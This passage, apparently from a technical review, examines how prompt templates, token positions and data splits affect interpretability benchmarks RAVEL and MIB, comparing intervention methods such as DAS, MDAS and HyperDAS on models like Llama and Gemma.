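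Llama2-7B had a different set of collapse cases, only 21 of 21,919 facts, all with subjects that ended in a period. Yang and colleagues don't explain these cases, but later work by Sun, Canziani and colleagues suggests a reason. Periods and line breaks can attend mostly to themselves in early layers, so they can develop massive activations too. If this is the cause, the last token of a name such as "Washington, D.C." could be a poor place to intervene, wherever the name appears.

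### Start tokens and templates that begin with the entity

Llama and Mistral tokenizers add a start token before the text, so a city at the beginning of a template is the second token or later. GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen models normally have no such token. Yang and colleagues found that Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B did not collapse on the cases that made GPT-2-XL and GPT-J collapse, but they did without the start token.

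When the start token is removed, the token that now comes first takes over its role, at least in Llama models. Many attention heads direct much of their attention to the first position regardless of the text, a pattern known as an attention sink. Peng and colleagues counted the heads that gave this position more than 30% of their attention. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the start token reduced the share of such heads from 93.7% to 89.4%, and from the third layer on it made almost no difference. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) reports a similar result for Llama-2-7B, where the first position remained a strong sink after the start token was moved to position 16.

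In Mistral-7B, the share fell from 87.5% to 1.9%, so its attention sink depends on the start token itself. Yet Mistral-7B also collapsed without the start token in Yang and colleagues' tests. A weak attention sink is therefore not enough to show that an entity in first position is safe to edit.

The problem arises when a model has no start token and a city's name is a single token. The template "{E} is a city in the continent of" then puts the city in first position, while a few-shot or JSON template doesn't. If the base prompt uses one kind of template and the source prompt uses the other, the difference between the two vectors includes the massive activation. If that activation is 1,000 in one coordinate, and the direction learned by DAS has a component of only 0.01 along that coordinate, the swap still changes the vector by 10 along the learned direction. This could easily be larger than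 the difference between Asia and Europe along that direction.

The effect also depends on the entity. When a template begins with the entity, the name's last token is the first token of the prompt only if the name is a single token, which "Sri Lanka" is not. Because template and entity interact, the effect doesn't cancel even when both prompts begin with their entities, unless both names are single tokens. A score averaged over all cities could hide the effect if most names have several tokens.

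The start token should mostly prevent the problem in the RAVEL results for Llama2-7B. A researcher who runs the same templates on GPT-2 or Pythia, or leaves out the start token when preparing Llama's input, could mistake an effect of position for an effect of wording.

Representations of entities later in the prompt are not completely stable either. *Keys to Robust Edits* (2024) describes internal keys as sensitive to word order and context, and shows that keys for different phrasings of "Slovenia" vary in Llama2-7B. But rephrasing a reference to an entity is a larger change than moving the same name, so this is weak evidence about the effect of position alone.

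### Why the baselines change only the last entity token

The second choice is which token to change. As a baseline, Huang and colleagues changed only the last entity token, where the model has processed the whole name. They expected the best methods to use other tokens too, such as those in the rest of the name.

Changing one token's vector can fail even if that token carries the attribute. If the tokenizer splits "Paris" into "Par" and "is", replacing the vector at "is" leaves the one at "Par" unchanged, and later tokens can still attend to it. With a longer name such as "Rio de Janeiro", replacing one vector leaves more of the original name. The change can also fail if it is made at too late a layer. If the prompt's final token already encodes "Europe" by layer 16, changing the city's vector at layer 20 will not remove it.

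The best token to change depends on the layer. It may depend on the template too, because the tokens after a city's name can pick up information about the city, and these tokens differ between templates. A plain sentence might continue with "is", while a JSON record continues with a quotation mark and a comma.

Testing every pair of base and source token positions takes a lot of compute. With 12 tokens in the base prompt and 8 in the source prompt, there are 96 pairs at each layer, and ordinary DAS would have to be trained separately for each one. Later benchmarks, including MIB, test their own selection of token positions.

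### How HyperDAS chooses tokens and a subspace

HyperDAS, developed by Sun and colleagues, replaces this search with a hypernetwork, a network that produces the settings for an intervention on another network. The researcher still chooses the layer. In one example, the base prompt is "Vienna is in", the source prompt is "I love Paris", and the description of the target attribute is "The country of a city".

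1. The hypernetwork processes the description in eight transformer blocks. These can also attend to the vectors that the target model, Llama3-8B, computes for both prompts at every layer. The result is a single vector $e$.
2. Using $e$, the hypernetwork scores every pairing of a base token with a source token. It also scores the option of leaving each base token unchanged, and converts the scores to weights between 0 and 1.
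3. A small network converts $e$ into another vector $v$, which determines the subspace. HyperDAS starts with a learned matrix $R'$ of 128 perpendicular directions, which is the same for every input, and reflects them:

$$R = R'\left(I - 2\,\frac{vv^\top}{v^\top v}\right)$$

4. The intervention then proceeds as in DAS, with the chosen tokens and subspace. If it succeeds, Llama3-8B answers "France" instead of "Austria".

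A reflection preserves lengths and angles, so the 128 directions remain perpendicular. Ordinary DAS has one subspace for each attribute, whereas HyperDAS can adjust its subspace for each pair of prompts.

The following invented weights show how the token choice works.

| Base token | Paired with "love" | Paired with "Paris" | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| last token of "Vienna" | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
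| "is" | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

During training, HyperDAS blends vectors according to the weights. For the last token of "Vienna", the replacement would be 0.1 times the vector for "love", plus 0.7 times the vector for "Paris", plus 0.2 times its original vector. Blending lets training adjust the weights gradually. During testing, HyperDAS keeps a pairing only if its weight is the highest in both its row and its column. It would pair "Vienna" with "Paris" and leave "is" unchanged.

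Training HyperDAS includes a penalty when the weights for one source token add up to more than 1 across the base tokens. Without the penalty, HyperDAS learned to copy the source entity's last token to most of the base prompt. With too strong a penalty, it blended many vectors together. Both versions failed when testing allowed only one-to-one pairs. For occupations, these two versions and the one with a usable localization all had Disentangle scores of about 94% when Sun and colleagues allowed blending, so only the one-to-one test distinguished the usable one.

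### Scores on RAVEL

Sun and colleagues compared HyperDAS with MDAS on Llama3-8B, where both methods worked best around layer 15. MDAS always intervened at the last entity token. The table gives percentages for the main version of HyperDAS, which was trained separately for each entity type.

| Entity type | MDAS Cause | MDAS Iso | MDAS Disentangle | HyperDAS Cause | HyperDAS Iso | HyperDAS Disentangle |
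|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | 55.8 | 77.9 | 66.9 | 70.8 | 93.9 | 82.4 |
| Nobel laureate | 56.0 | 93.5 | 74.8 | 55.4 | 95.1 | 75.3 |
| Occupation | 50.7 | 88.1 | 69.4 | 50.4 | 99.1 | 74.8 |
| Physical object | 85.0 | 97.9 | 91.5 | 92.7 | 97.2 | 95.0 |
| Verb | 74.3 | 79.6 | 77.0 | 93.0 | 98.9 | 96.0 |

The reported average rose from 76.0 with MDAS to 84.7 with HyperDAS, mostly because of gains on cities and verbs. The two methods scored almost the same on laureates. A single HyperDAS model trained on all five entity types averaged 80.7. In a test with one city attribute, training HyperDAS took about 2.4 times as much computation as MDAS.

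These gains don't show how much the choice of token matters, because HyperDAS also adapts its subspace to each pair. When Sun and colleagues removed several components in turn, the Disentangle score for cities fell from 82.4 to 76.1 when the hypernetwork could not attend to Llama3-8B's vectors, and to 49.1 when the intervention replaced whole vectors instead of a subspace. They did not test a version that kept the adaptive subspace but always used the last entity token, which would separate the effect of token choice from that of the subspace.

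The scores also combine all the templates for an entity type, so HyperDAS could work much better with some templates than others without the table showing it. No prompt appeared in both training and testing, but a prompt can be new because of its entity, its template or both.

### Which tokens HyperDAS selects

For cities, HyperDAS nearly always took information from the source entity's name, whether it intervened at layer 7, 15 or 29. The base token it changed varied much more. At layer 15, this was usually part of the city's name, which supports RAVEL's choice of token for the middle layers. At layer 7, HyperDAS chose erratically, sometimes picking the start token. At layer 29, it often selected punctuation in JSON prompts. Other tokens, such as the "is" after a city's name, made up 36% of the choices at layer 7 and 29% at layer 29.

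Plain sentences contain no JSON punctuation, so the preferred token at layer 29 must depend at least partly on the template. Sun and colleagues don't break down the choices by template, so the size of this effect is unknown.

For city names with three tokens, HyperDAS usually read from the last token of the source name but wrote to the second-last token of the base name. This is odd if both tokens are supposed to mark where Llama3-8B represents the attribute. Sun and colleagues therefore trained a symmetric version, which encourages the same choice in both prompts, and it tended to select the last token in both.

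For cities, the symmetric version had a Disentangle score of 83.9, slightly above the main version's 82.4. A high score therefore didn't require writing to the second-last token, and the selection of that token is weak evidence that the attribute is located there. The symmetric version did much worse on verbs, however, with a score of 62.6.

HyperDAS selected more than one token in 53% of cases. This fits Huang and colleagues' suggestion that an attribute may be spread over several tokens. But a method trained for high scores may also change a second token that helps only slightly. Repeating the intervention with just the strongest pair would show how often the others are needed.

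### A trivial solution and the mask that blocks it

Because the hypernetwork can attend to the base prompt, it can get a perfect score without isolating the target attribute. Suppose the target attribute is latitude and the base prompt is "Vienna, known for its Imperial palaces, is a city in the country of". The words "country of" show that the answer should stay the same, so the hypernetwork can skip the intervention. When the base prompt is about latitude instead, it can replace everything about Vienna with everything about Paris. If those replacements always worked, Cause and Iso would both be 1, even though no subspace separated latitude from country.

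Sun and colleagues found that HyperDAS learned to skip the intervention in this way. To prevent this, they hid everything in the base prompt from the first mention of the attribute onward. In the Vienna example, this hides "country of" but leaves the city's name visible. The vectors for the visible words contain no information about the hidden ones.

The mask is less suited to templates where the attribute comes before the entity, such as "city to country: Toronto is in Canada. {E} is in". Hiding everything from "country" onward would also hide the entity, but hiding less could reveal the question through "country" or the worked example. Sun and colleagues don't explain how they handle this case.

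The mask also prevents HyperDAS from selecting the hidden tokens, which in the Vienna prompt include the final "of", where the model produces its answer. By layer 29, much of the relevant information may already have reached that token. HyperDAS may therefore have chosen the JSON punctuation at this layer because it was the best option still available, even though Llama3-8B mainly represents the attribute elsewhere.

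### Finding information or adding it

Even with the mask, a powerful method might steer the model toward the desired answer instead of finding how the model represents the attribute. Let $\delta = h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}}$ be the difference between two paired vectors, and let $x = R^\top R\,\delta$ be the change that the intervention makes. Since $x$ is a projection of $\delta$, we have $x \cdot x = x \cdot \delta$, which we can rewrite as

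$$\left\lVert x - \tfrac{1}{2}\delta \right\rVert = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \delta \rVert$$

The change therefore lies on a sphere with $\delta$ as its diameter. It can't be longer than $\delta$, but its direction can vary widely with the subspace. Ordinary DAS must find one subspace that works for every pair. HyperDAS can adapt $R$ after processing both prompts, so it could recognize Paris and choose a change that happens to produce "France". HyperDAS can only reflect a single set of directions, which restricts its options, but it still has much more freedom than DAS.

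Sun and colleagues offer some evidence that the subspaces reflect the attribute. The vectors $v$ formed clusters by attribute, and those for latitude and longitude were especially similar. However, HyperDAS receives a description of the attribute, so its vectors would probably cluster somewhat even if it were steering the model.

A stricter test would fix one average subspace for each attribute and apply it to new cities and templates. If the scores stayed high, HyperDAS would not need to tailor the subspace to each pair. Training on a model with random weights was a useful check for Boundless DAS and would be for HyperDAS too.

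## RAVEL's test on unseen templates

When Huang and colleagues first tested eight methods on Llama2-7B, they ran one test on unseen entities and another on unseen templates. Their results therefore separate the effect of a new template from that of a new entity, which the HyperDAS scores don't.

### The Entity and Context splits

In the Entity split, Huang and colleagues randomly assigned 50% of the entities to training, 25% to development and 25% to testing. All three sets use the same templates. If Paris is a training city and Tokyo is a test city, a method can be trained on "Paris is a city in the continent of" and tested on "Tokyo is a city in the continent of".

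For the Context split, RAVEL divides the templates for each attribute in the same proportions, and all three parts use the same entities. A method can learn from "Paris is a city in the continent of" and then be tested on a JSON record with Paris's continent left to fill in.

The two tests also use different training data. Training on the Entity split uses 400 of the 800 cities left after filtering, with all 90 templates, while training on the Context split uses all 800 cities with about 45 templates.

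### Which templates remain after filtering

Huang and colleagues ranked the entities of each type by Llama2-7B's accuracy over all templates, and the templates by its accuracy over all entities. They kept the highest-ranked entities and templates.

| Entity type | Entities kept | Templates kept | Accuracy | Test pairs, Entity | Test pairs, Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | 800 of 3,552 | 90 of 150 | 97.1% | 15,000 | 33,000 |
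| Nobel laureate | 600 of 928 | 60 of 100 | 94.3% | 9,000 | 23,000 |
| Verb | 600 of 986 | 40 of 60 | 95.1% | 12,000 | 20,000 |
| Physical object | 400 of 563 | 40 of 60 | 94.3% | 4,000 | 6,000 |
| Occupation | 400 of 799 | 30 of 50 | 96.4% | 10,000 | 16,000 |

Filtering makes the Context test easier. If Llama2-7B gives a city's country correctly in sentences but not in JSON records, that city ranks lower, so the cities that remain tend to be ones whose answers stay correct when the prompt is reworded. Filtering also removes templates on which the model gets many cities wrong.

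The ranking pools all templates for an entity type, so attributes that are harder for the model can lose more templates. Huang and colleagues partly offset this by relaxing the accuracy check for some attributes. For example, they accepted a latitude or longitude within 2 of the true value and allowed variations in the model's transcription of a verb's pronunciation.

### The choice of layer

The paper's main text and an appendix describe the choice of layer differently. According to the main text, Huang and colleagues evaluated each method at every layer and reported its highest score on the test split. According to the appendix, they chose the settings on the development split and ran the test once, using layer 16 for cities and layer 7 for everything else. Picking the highest test score from 32 layers would favor layers that happened to do well on the test prompts, a bias the appendix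 procedure avoids.

RAVEL also plots the scores of the MDAS feature for a city's country at each layer. The Cause score was already fairly high at layer 8. The Iso score rose from about 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16, where the Disentangle score peaked. In earlier layers, the features failed on unseen cities. The plot covers only the Entity split, so we don't know whether the peak would be at the same layer for unseen templates.

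### Scores for the eight methods

The table gives Disentangle scores in percent, averaged over the attributes of each entity type and then over the five types. Full replacement is a baseline that swaps the entire vector at the last entity token, regardless of the target attribute.

| Method | Unseen entities | Unseen templates | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full replacement | 40.5 | 39.5 | −1.0 |
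| PCA | 39.5 | 39.1 | −0.4 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6 | 46.8 | −1.8 |
| RLAP | 48.8 | 50.9 | +2.1 |
| DBM | 52.2 | 49.8 | −2.4 |
| DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 | +0.8 |
| MDBM | 53.7 | 53.9 | +0.2 |
| MDAS | 60.1 | 65.6 | +5.5 |

MDAS had the highest score in both tests and scored higher on unseen templates than on unseen entities. Most other methods' scores differed little between the two tests. Full replacement learns no feature from the training prompts, so its one-point drop must come from the test prompts themselves or the choice of layer, not from a feature that fails to generalize. The differences for PCA, DAS and MDBM are no larger than that. Each score also comes from a single run on a single random split, so the results don't show how much the scores would vary by chance.

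Full replacement scored 40.5. Doing nothing and replacing every attribute both score 50, as does any mixture of the two, so the lower score suggests that the model often gave an answer that belonged to neither entity. Inserting a complete vector from another prompt apparently disrupts some answers without replacing them with the other entity's.

Splitting the MDAS score into its two parts gives a clearer picture.

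| Entity type | Iso, unseen entities | Iso, unseen templates | Cause, unseen entities | Cause, unseen templates | Change in Disentangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | 89.8 | 85.9 | 57.1 | 55.4 | −2.8 |
| Nobel laureate | 87.6 | 86.9 | 34.0 | 51.5 | +8.4 |
| Verb | 90.2 | 80.8 | 8.8 | 26.8 | +4.3 |
| Physical object | 88.0 | 85.5 | 33.9 | 61.4 | +12.5 |
| Occupation | 83.4 | 75.9 | 28.5 | 45.8 | +4.9 |

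For every entity type, MDAS, the best method, was worse at leaving other attributes unchanged on unseen templates than on unseen entities. Its Iso score, averaged over the five types, was 83.0 on unseen templates and 87.8 on unseen entities. Its Cause score was higher on unseen templates for every type except cities. The Cause averages were 48.2 on unseen templates and 32.5 on unseen entities, so on average MDAS produced the intended change less than half the time in both settings.

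The same breakdown explains why MDAS led DAS by more on unseen templates (8.3 points) than on unseen entities (3.6). DAS's average Cause score was about 15 points higher than MDAS's in both tests, but its average Iso score was only 51.1 on unseen templates, compared with 65.2 on unseen entities. DAS has no training loss for isolation, and its features apparently had worse side effects on prompts with new wording.

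MDAS also trains each feature on more kinds of base prompt. To learn a country feature, DAS uses base prompts about countries, whereas MDAS uses base prompts about all six city attributes. Those prompts include more prefixes, which could help MDAS avoid copying differences between templates. The experiments don't separate this possible advantage from the effect of the isolation losses.

Whether unseen templates or unseen entities are harder depends on the entity type. All seven methods with a published breakdown scored lower on unseen templates than on unseen entities for cities, but higher for physical objects. Averaging over the five entity types hides these opposite results.

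### Two attributes with opposite results

The contrasts are largest for individual attributes. Huang and colleagues list Iso before Cause in their per-attribute tables, so the entry "86.4 51.7" for MDAS on language means an Iso score of 86.4 and a Cause score of 51.7. The next table gives only the Cause scores for a city's language and a laureate's country of birth.

| Method | Language, unseen entities | Language, unseen templates | Country of birth, unseen entities | Country of birth, unseen templates |
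|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 33.3 | 19.0 | 70.0 | 73.2 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 5.0 | 4.5 | 49.0 | 38.3 |
| RLAP | 48.0 | 43.0 | 8.7 | 67.3 |
| DBM | 54.3 | 36.0 | 32.0 | 50.2 |
| DAS | 74.0 | 54.0 | 25.3 | 72.8 |
| MDBM | 52.3 | 32.0 | 36.3 | 54.2 |
| MDAS | 51.7 | 20.0 | 28.0 | 72.8 |

With MDAS, the Cause score for language was 51.7 on unseen cities but only 20.0 on unseen templates. Every other method also scored lower for language on unseen templates. Language accounts for most of the difference between the two MDAS scores for cities. The average Cause score for the other five city attributes is higher on unseen templates (62.4) than on unseen cities (58.2).

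The MDAS result is reversed for a laureate's country of birth, at 28.0 on unseen laureates and 72.8 on unseen templates. Language and country of birth barely affect the overall score, because each is one of several attributes in one of five entity types. The lower result for language reduces the MDAS average by less than half a point.

PCA's results help explain the difference. PCA usually scored best with its largest features, which used up to about half of the vector's dimensions, so it comes closer than the other methods to replacing all the information about the entity. For country of birth, its Cause score was 70.0 on unseen laureates and 73.2 on unseen templates, so changing enough of the vector changes the model's output on both sets of prompts. The low MDAS score on unseen laureates probably means that the subspace learned from the training laureates did not encode country of birth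 for other people.

For language, PCA also scored lower on unseen templates (19.0) than on unseen cities (33.3). This suggests that any intervention at the city's name would have less effect on the language templates in the test. That would explain part of the MDAS result but perhaps not all of it, because the MDAS score fell by a larger proportion.

The public templates suggest two reasons why the language attribute might be difficult. One is that the form of the answer varies. In *mib ravel*, a JSON record whose worked example gives Beijing's language as "Chinese" has the label "Chinese" for Tianshui. Where the worked example uses "Mandarin Chinese", the label for Hailun is also "Mandarin Chinese". If an intervention transfers the right language but the model writes it in the other form, an exact comparison counts the result as a failure.

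Language templates also differ more from one another than country templates do. They include "People in {E} usually speak" and "The official language of {E} is", as well as JSON records with fields named "lang", "language" and "official language". A random split could easily put an unusual wording in the test set.

The number of test pairs for language also seems to be small. All seven Cause scores for language are multiples of 0.5 on unseen templates, which suggests 200 pairs, and fit multiples of one-third on unseen cities, which suggests 300. If so, MDAS changed the language in 40 of 200 cases on unseen templates and in 155 of 300 on unseen cities. That gap is too large for chance differences between pairs to explain, but one or two difficult templates could still produce it. An average of 20% could come from four templates at 20% each, or from one at 80% and three at 0%.

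### How the choice of settings affects Cause and Iso

For each attribute, the published Cause and Iso scores are the pair with the best average. A larger feature generally raises Cause and lowers Iso, so the balance between them depends partly on which feature size scored best. For language, MDAS had a higher Iso score on unseen templates (90.3) than on unseen cities (86.4), but a much lower Cause score. A smaller feature could produce that pattern.

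However, the feature size can't explain the whole difference. The average of Cause and Iso for language was 69.1 on unseen cities and 55.2 on unseen templates. If another feature size in the search had kept Cause high while losing less Iso, its average would have been higher.

We also need both scores to recognize a feature that does almost nothing. The autoencoder's feature for language had a Cause score of 5.0 and an Iso score of 91.8 on unseen cities, and 4.5 and 88.6 on unseen templates. Its results were stable because it rarely changed the language in either test. An intervention with no effect on any prompt would have the same scores on new templates as on old ones, with a Disentangle score of about 50.

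On unseen templates, DAS scored 13.9 on Iso and 7.5 on Cause for a laureate's year of birth. It disrupted most answers about other attributes and rarely produced the source's year, so its average of 10.7 was far below the average for no intervention.

### The missing score for familiar prompts

The higher MDAS score on unseen templates doesn't show that changing the template lowers the score only slightly. To measure the drop, we would need the score on familiar entities with familiar templates, which Huang and colleagues don't report.

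| | Familiar templates | Unseen templates |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar entities | not reported | 65.6 |
| Unseen entities | 60.1 | not reported |

Let $S$ be the missing MDAS score for familiar entities and templates. The costs are then

$$\text{cost of new templates} = S - 65.6 \qquad\qquad \text{cost of new entities} = S - 60.1$$

If $S$ were 67, the score would drop by 1.4 points on new templates and 6.9 on new entities. If $S$ were 85, it would drop by 19.4 and 24.9. The published scores fit both cases, but we would describe the feature as robust to rewording in the first and fragile in the second.

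Even the 5.5-point difference between the two drops in score is approximate, because the calculation assumes that $S$ is the same for both splits. Each split has its own features, trained on half the entities in one case and half the templates in the other. Scoring each feature on pairs from its own training data would give the missing baseline for each split.

RAVEL also reports no score for prompts in which both the entity and the template are new. The drops in score from a new entity and a new template might add up, but they might not. For example, a feature that relies on recognizing familiar cities could still work when Paris appears in a new template but fail when the same template contains a city from outside the training data.

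### Familiar entities and memorization

The linear probe results suggest that familiar entities raise accuracy a lot. Huang and colleagues trained probes on vectors from layer 7 and tested them on each split's development set. On unseen templates, accuracy was 1.00 for every attribute except an occupation's gender bias, where it was 0.99. On unseen entities, it ranged from 0.96 for a city's continent to 0.00 for three of the four verb attributes.

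The table compares some of these accuracies with the Cause scores of MDAS, which also used layer 7 for laureates and verbs. The MDAS scores come from the test part of each split.

| Attribute | Probe, unseen entities | Probe, unseen templates | MDAS Cause, unseen entities | MDAS Cause, unseen templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laureate's gender | 0.93 | 1.00 | 78.0 | 73.0 |
| Laureate's field | 0.82 | 1.00 | 58.0 | 72.0 |
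| Laureate's country of birth | 0.63 | 1.00 | 28.0 | 72.8 |
| Year of the award | 0.08 | 1.00 | 4.0 | 27.4 |
| Year of birth | 0.01 | 1.00 | 2.0 | 12.3 |
| Verb's past tense | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.2 | 17.3 |

Past tense is the clearest example of an attribute that a probe can predict just by identifying familiar entities. RAVEL has 986 verbs and 986 past-tense forms, so a probe trained on "walk" can learn to match the verb's vector with "walked", but it learns no such match for a verb missing from the training data.

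The results for laureates' birth years follow the same pattern. With 145 possible years, random guessing would have an accuracy of about 0.007. The probe's accuracy is close to that on unseen laureates, at 0.01, but it is 1.00 on familiar ones, which suggests that it memorized them.

Copying everything that identifies the source laureate would lower the Iso score, so recognizing entities is not enough for a successful intervention. The MDAS Iso score for country of birth on unseen templates was 86.6, so the feature separated this attribute from the others for the laureates in the training data. However, the much lower Cause score on unseen laureates suggests that this separation often depended on those particular people.

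A probe can succeed where an intervention fails. On unseen templates, the probe identified every familiar laureate's year of birth from the vector, but the MDAS swap, which also had to preserve the other attributes, changed the model's answer to the source's year only 12.3% of the time.

For attributes like these, a good score on the Context split means a feature fitted to known entities still works when the wording changes. A researcher who wants a general feature for country of birth also needs it to work on people it wasn't fitted to.

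### Many test pairs from few templates

The Context test for cities has 33,000 pairs, but they come from few templates. If the 90 templates were spread evenly over the six attributes, each attribute would have 15. A 50/25/25 split would then leave seven or eight templates per attribute for training and about four each for development and testing. Occupations have 30 templates and four attributes, so the same assumptions would give only about two test templates per attribute.

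By this estimate, each city template in the test set contributes roughly 1,500 pairs. Adding more cities would make the score for these few templates more precise but reveal little about other wordings, so judging uncertainty by the number of pairs understates the part that comes from the choice of templates. The templates are probably spread unevenly across attributes, because Huang and colleagues filtered them without fixing a number for each.

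In the evaluation data format that Huang and colleagues document, the `split` field holds the base template and the `source_split` field holds the source template, so anyone who reruns the benchmark could score each base template separately. These scores would show whether the low Cause score for language comes from one difficult wording or from all of them. Grouping the same results by source template would help show whether the problem lies in the vector that the intervention copies.

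### Near-duplicates among the templates

Huang and colleagues split the templates at random rather than by family, so the same format can appear in both training and testing. A test template can therefore be absent from the training data and still closely resemble one that is there.

Templates in *mib ravel* can be very similar to one another. The dataset has 64 distinct templates for three attributes. At least 22 of them appear in the opening rows, which all ask for a city's country, and those templates follow only four patterns.

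| Pattern | Templates | Text after the city |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence with one worked example, such as "city to country: Tokyo is in Japan. {E} is in" | 9 | "is in" |
| JSON record with one worked example | 11 | a field named "country" |
| JSON record with no worked example | 1 | a field named "country" |
| JSON fragment that begins with "lang" and "English" | 1 | a field named "country" |

Twenty of the 22 templates have a near-duplicate that differs only in the worked example, such as one that uses Rome and Italy instead of Tokyo and Japan. All 22 have different prefixes, but they share only two suffixes. RAVEL's full collection also contains plainer country templates, such as "{E} is a city in the country of".

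Since *mib ravel* doesn't include RAVEL's split labels, it can't tell us how many near-duplicates fell on opposite sides. But we can work out what a random split would do with these 22 templates. Suppose 11 go into training, and one of the nine sentences about countries goes into the test set. The chance that none of the other eight is among the 11 training templates is

$$\binom{13}{11}\Big/\binom{21}{11} = \frac{78}{352{,}716}$$

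or about 1 in 4,500. For one of the 11 JSON records with a worked example, the chance is smaller still. Almost every few-shot template in the test set would therefore have a near-duplicate in training.

For such a template, the test measures whether an intervention still works after the worked example changes from Tokyo to Rome. The format and the question stay the same, so a feature could pass without working when the format changes from sentences to JSON records.

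Templates for different attributes can also overlap, and Huang and colleagues split the templates separately for each attribute. The JSON record that asks for a city's continent without a worked example could therefore be in training while the matching record for latitude, which gives the city the same vector, is in the test set. MDAS trains on base prompts about every attribute, so it could already have processed the exact vector for Paris that appears in the "unseen" latitude prompt.

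The public dataset allows an exact count of these overlaps. The *Dataset Card for RAVEL* lists 442 city prompts for training, 397 for validation and 372 for testing. Of these 1,211 rows, 150 are attribute templates, so about 1,060 must be Wikipedia fragments that serve as source prompts. The `Source` field distinguishes the two kinds, and the `Attribute` field gives each template's question.

1. Keep the rows whose source is RAVEL, and group them by attribute and split. This gives the number of templates that each test score depends on before filtering for a particular model.
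2. Cut each template at the slot for the city. A test template has a familiar prefix if the text before the slot also occurs in training, for any attribute.
3. Replace the names and values in worked examples with placeholders. Test templates that then match a training template are near-duplicates.
4. Repeat the count with only the templates that remain after filtering, since these are the ones behind the published scores.

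A score on a test template that matches nothing in steps 2 and 3 would be better evidence that an intervention transfers. Some of these templates may still share a format with the training data. Testing transfer to a new format would require excluding a whole family of templates, such as every JSON record, from training.

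## Prompt choices in later benchmarks built on RAVEL

Huang and colleagues scored unseen entities and unseen templates separately, and the two tests sometimes gave opposite results for the same attribute. MIB, the broader benchmark from Mueller and colleagues, reuses RAVEL's city prompts but gives each method only one set of scores per attribute. To interpret such a score, we need to know what score an intervention with no effect would get and whether the test prompts are new.

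### MIB's causal model of a city

Mueller and colleagues start from a small causal model of how a language model might answer questions about a city. The causal model has one variable each for the city's continent, country and language, and a fourth for which attribute is being queried. For "Paris is on the continent of", the values are "Europe", "France", "French" and "continent". The output is the value of the queried attribute, which here is "Europe".

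An interchange intervention succeeds if the language model's output matches the causal model's output under the corresponding intervention. For example, when the country variable for Paris is set to Tokyo's value, the causal model outputs "Japan" for prompts about Paris's country, but still outputs "Europe" for its continent and "French" for its language.

In this causal model, the template only determines which attribute the prompt asks about, so a plain sentence and a JSON record that both ask for Paris's country are equivalent. If an intervention works with the sentence but fails with the JSON record, the failure lowers the score, but the causal model has no variable that accounts for the failure.

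Mueller and colleagues tested five methods on Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, intervening at either the last token of the city's name or the last token of the prompt. At each layer, they kept the token with the higher score. The table gives the percentage of successful interventions, averaged over layers, with the best layer in parentheses. DBM learns which coordinates to swap, and they applied it to the original coordinates, principal components or autoencoder entries.

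| Method | Gemma, continent | Gemma, country | Gemma, language | Llama, continent | Llama, country | Llama, language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 75 (85) | 57 (67) | 62 (70) | 75 (83) | 58 (64) | 63 (70) |
| DBM | 66 (71) | 53 (65) | 54 (58) | 68 (80) | 53 (59) | 58 (64) |
| DBM on PCA | 63 (70) | 47 (53) | 50 (56) | 62 (74) | 48 (54) | 53 (57) |
| DBM on SAE | 64 (72) | 49 (56) | 53 (59) | 64 (72) | 50 (57) | 55 (57) |
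| Full replacement | 48 (62) | 49 (57) | 45 (56) | 53 (62) | 47 (53) | 47 (57) |

DAS scored highest in every column. Country had the lowest average for every method that learns a feature.

### What an intervention that does nothing would score

In MIB's test of each attribute, half of the base prompts ask about that attribute and half ask about another one. Let $q$ be the share of pairs whose base prompt asks about the altered attribute, and let $s$ be the share of those pairs in which both cities have the same value. MIB keeps only prompts that the model answers correctly, so an intervention with no effect scores

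$$(1-q) + q\,s$$

With $q = 0.5$ and no shared values, this is 50%. If the two cities had the same value in a tenth of the relevant pairs, it would be 55%.

MIB's multiple-choice task provides a check on this reasoning. One variable in the task is the position of the correct option, and the source prompts change the position, the option letters or both. When only the letters change, intervening on the position variable should leave the answer unchanged, so an intervention that does nothing should score one-third. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* reports that random subspaces scored 33% on this task in all three models.

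Several RAVEL scores look weaker when compared with the 50% that doing nothing would score. For country, DBM on principal components averaged slightly less than that across layers, with 47% in Gemma and 48% in Llama. The best DAS score for country in Gemma was 67%. DAS could have reached that score by changing the country in only 34% of the relevant pairs without ever disturbing another attribute, or by changing it in 80% while preserving the other attributes in just 54%. The combined score doesn't distinguish these cases.

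A flawless full replacement would score about 50% here, as it would on the Disentangle score. Full replacement's best-layer scores are somewhat higher, at 53% to 62%, perhaps because some pairs of cities share a continent, country or language. Choosing the best result across many layers and two tokens could also raise the scores.

A researcher can measure the do-nothing score directly by replacing the city's vector after the last layer. No layer remains to use the new vector, so the answer can't change. Running this on one template's pairs would give that template's do-nothing score.

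### A question or a Wikipedia sentence as the source

Half of MIB's source prompts ask about a different attribute from the base prompt, such as "Tokyo is on the continent of" for the base prompt "Paris is in the country of". The other half are Wikipedia sentences that mention the source city.

The choice of source prompt affects the vector at the last token of the city's name only through the words before the city, but the whole prompt affects the vector at the final token. By the later layers, the final token's vector in the continent prompt probably encodes "Asia", so copying the whole vector would produce "Asia" when the intervention should produce "Japan".

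Mueller and colleagues report results for the country variable in Gemma-2 2B with two kinds of source prompt. When the source prompt asked about another attribute, full replacement did poorly at the final token in the later layers, whereas DAS reached high accuracy at layers 18 and 19. Scores were generally lower with Wikipedia sentences. Full replacement stayed around or below 50% at both the final token and the last token of the city's name, no better than making no intervention. DAS accuracy rose from the early to the middle layers, where the signal appeared at the city token.

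Mueller and colleagues consider Wikipedia sentences the harder test because they reduce accidental successes, in which the source prompt's answer happens to match the base prompt's. The end of a Wikipedia sentence may also have little to do with the city, leaving less to copy from the final token. The words before the city's name probably vary more in Wikipedia text than in a set of templates, so the source vectors at the name may vary in more ways. MIB doesn't test these explanations separately.

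The main table averages the results for both kinds of source prompt, so two methods could have the same score even if one depends much more on the final token of a question.

### Filtering and held-out prompts in MIB

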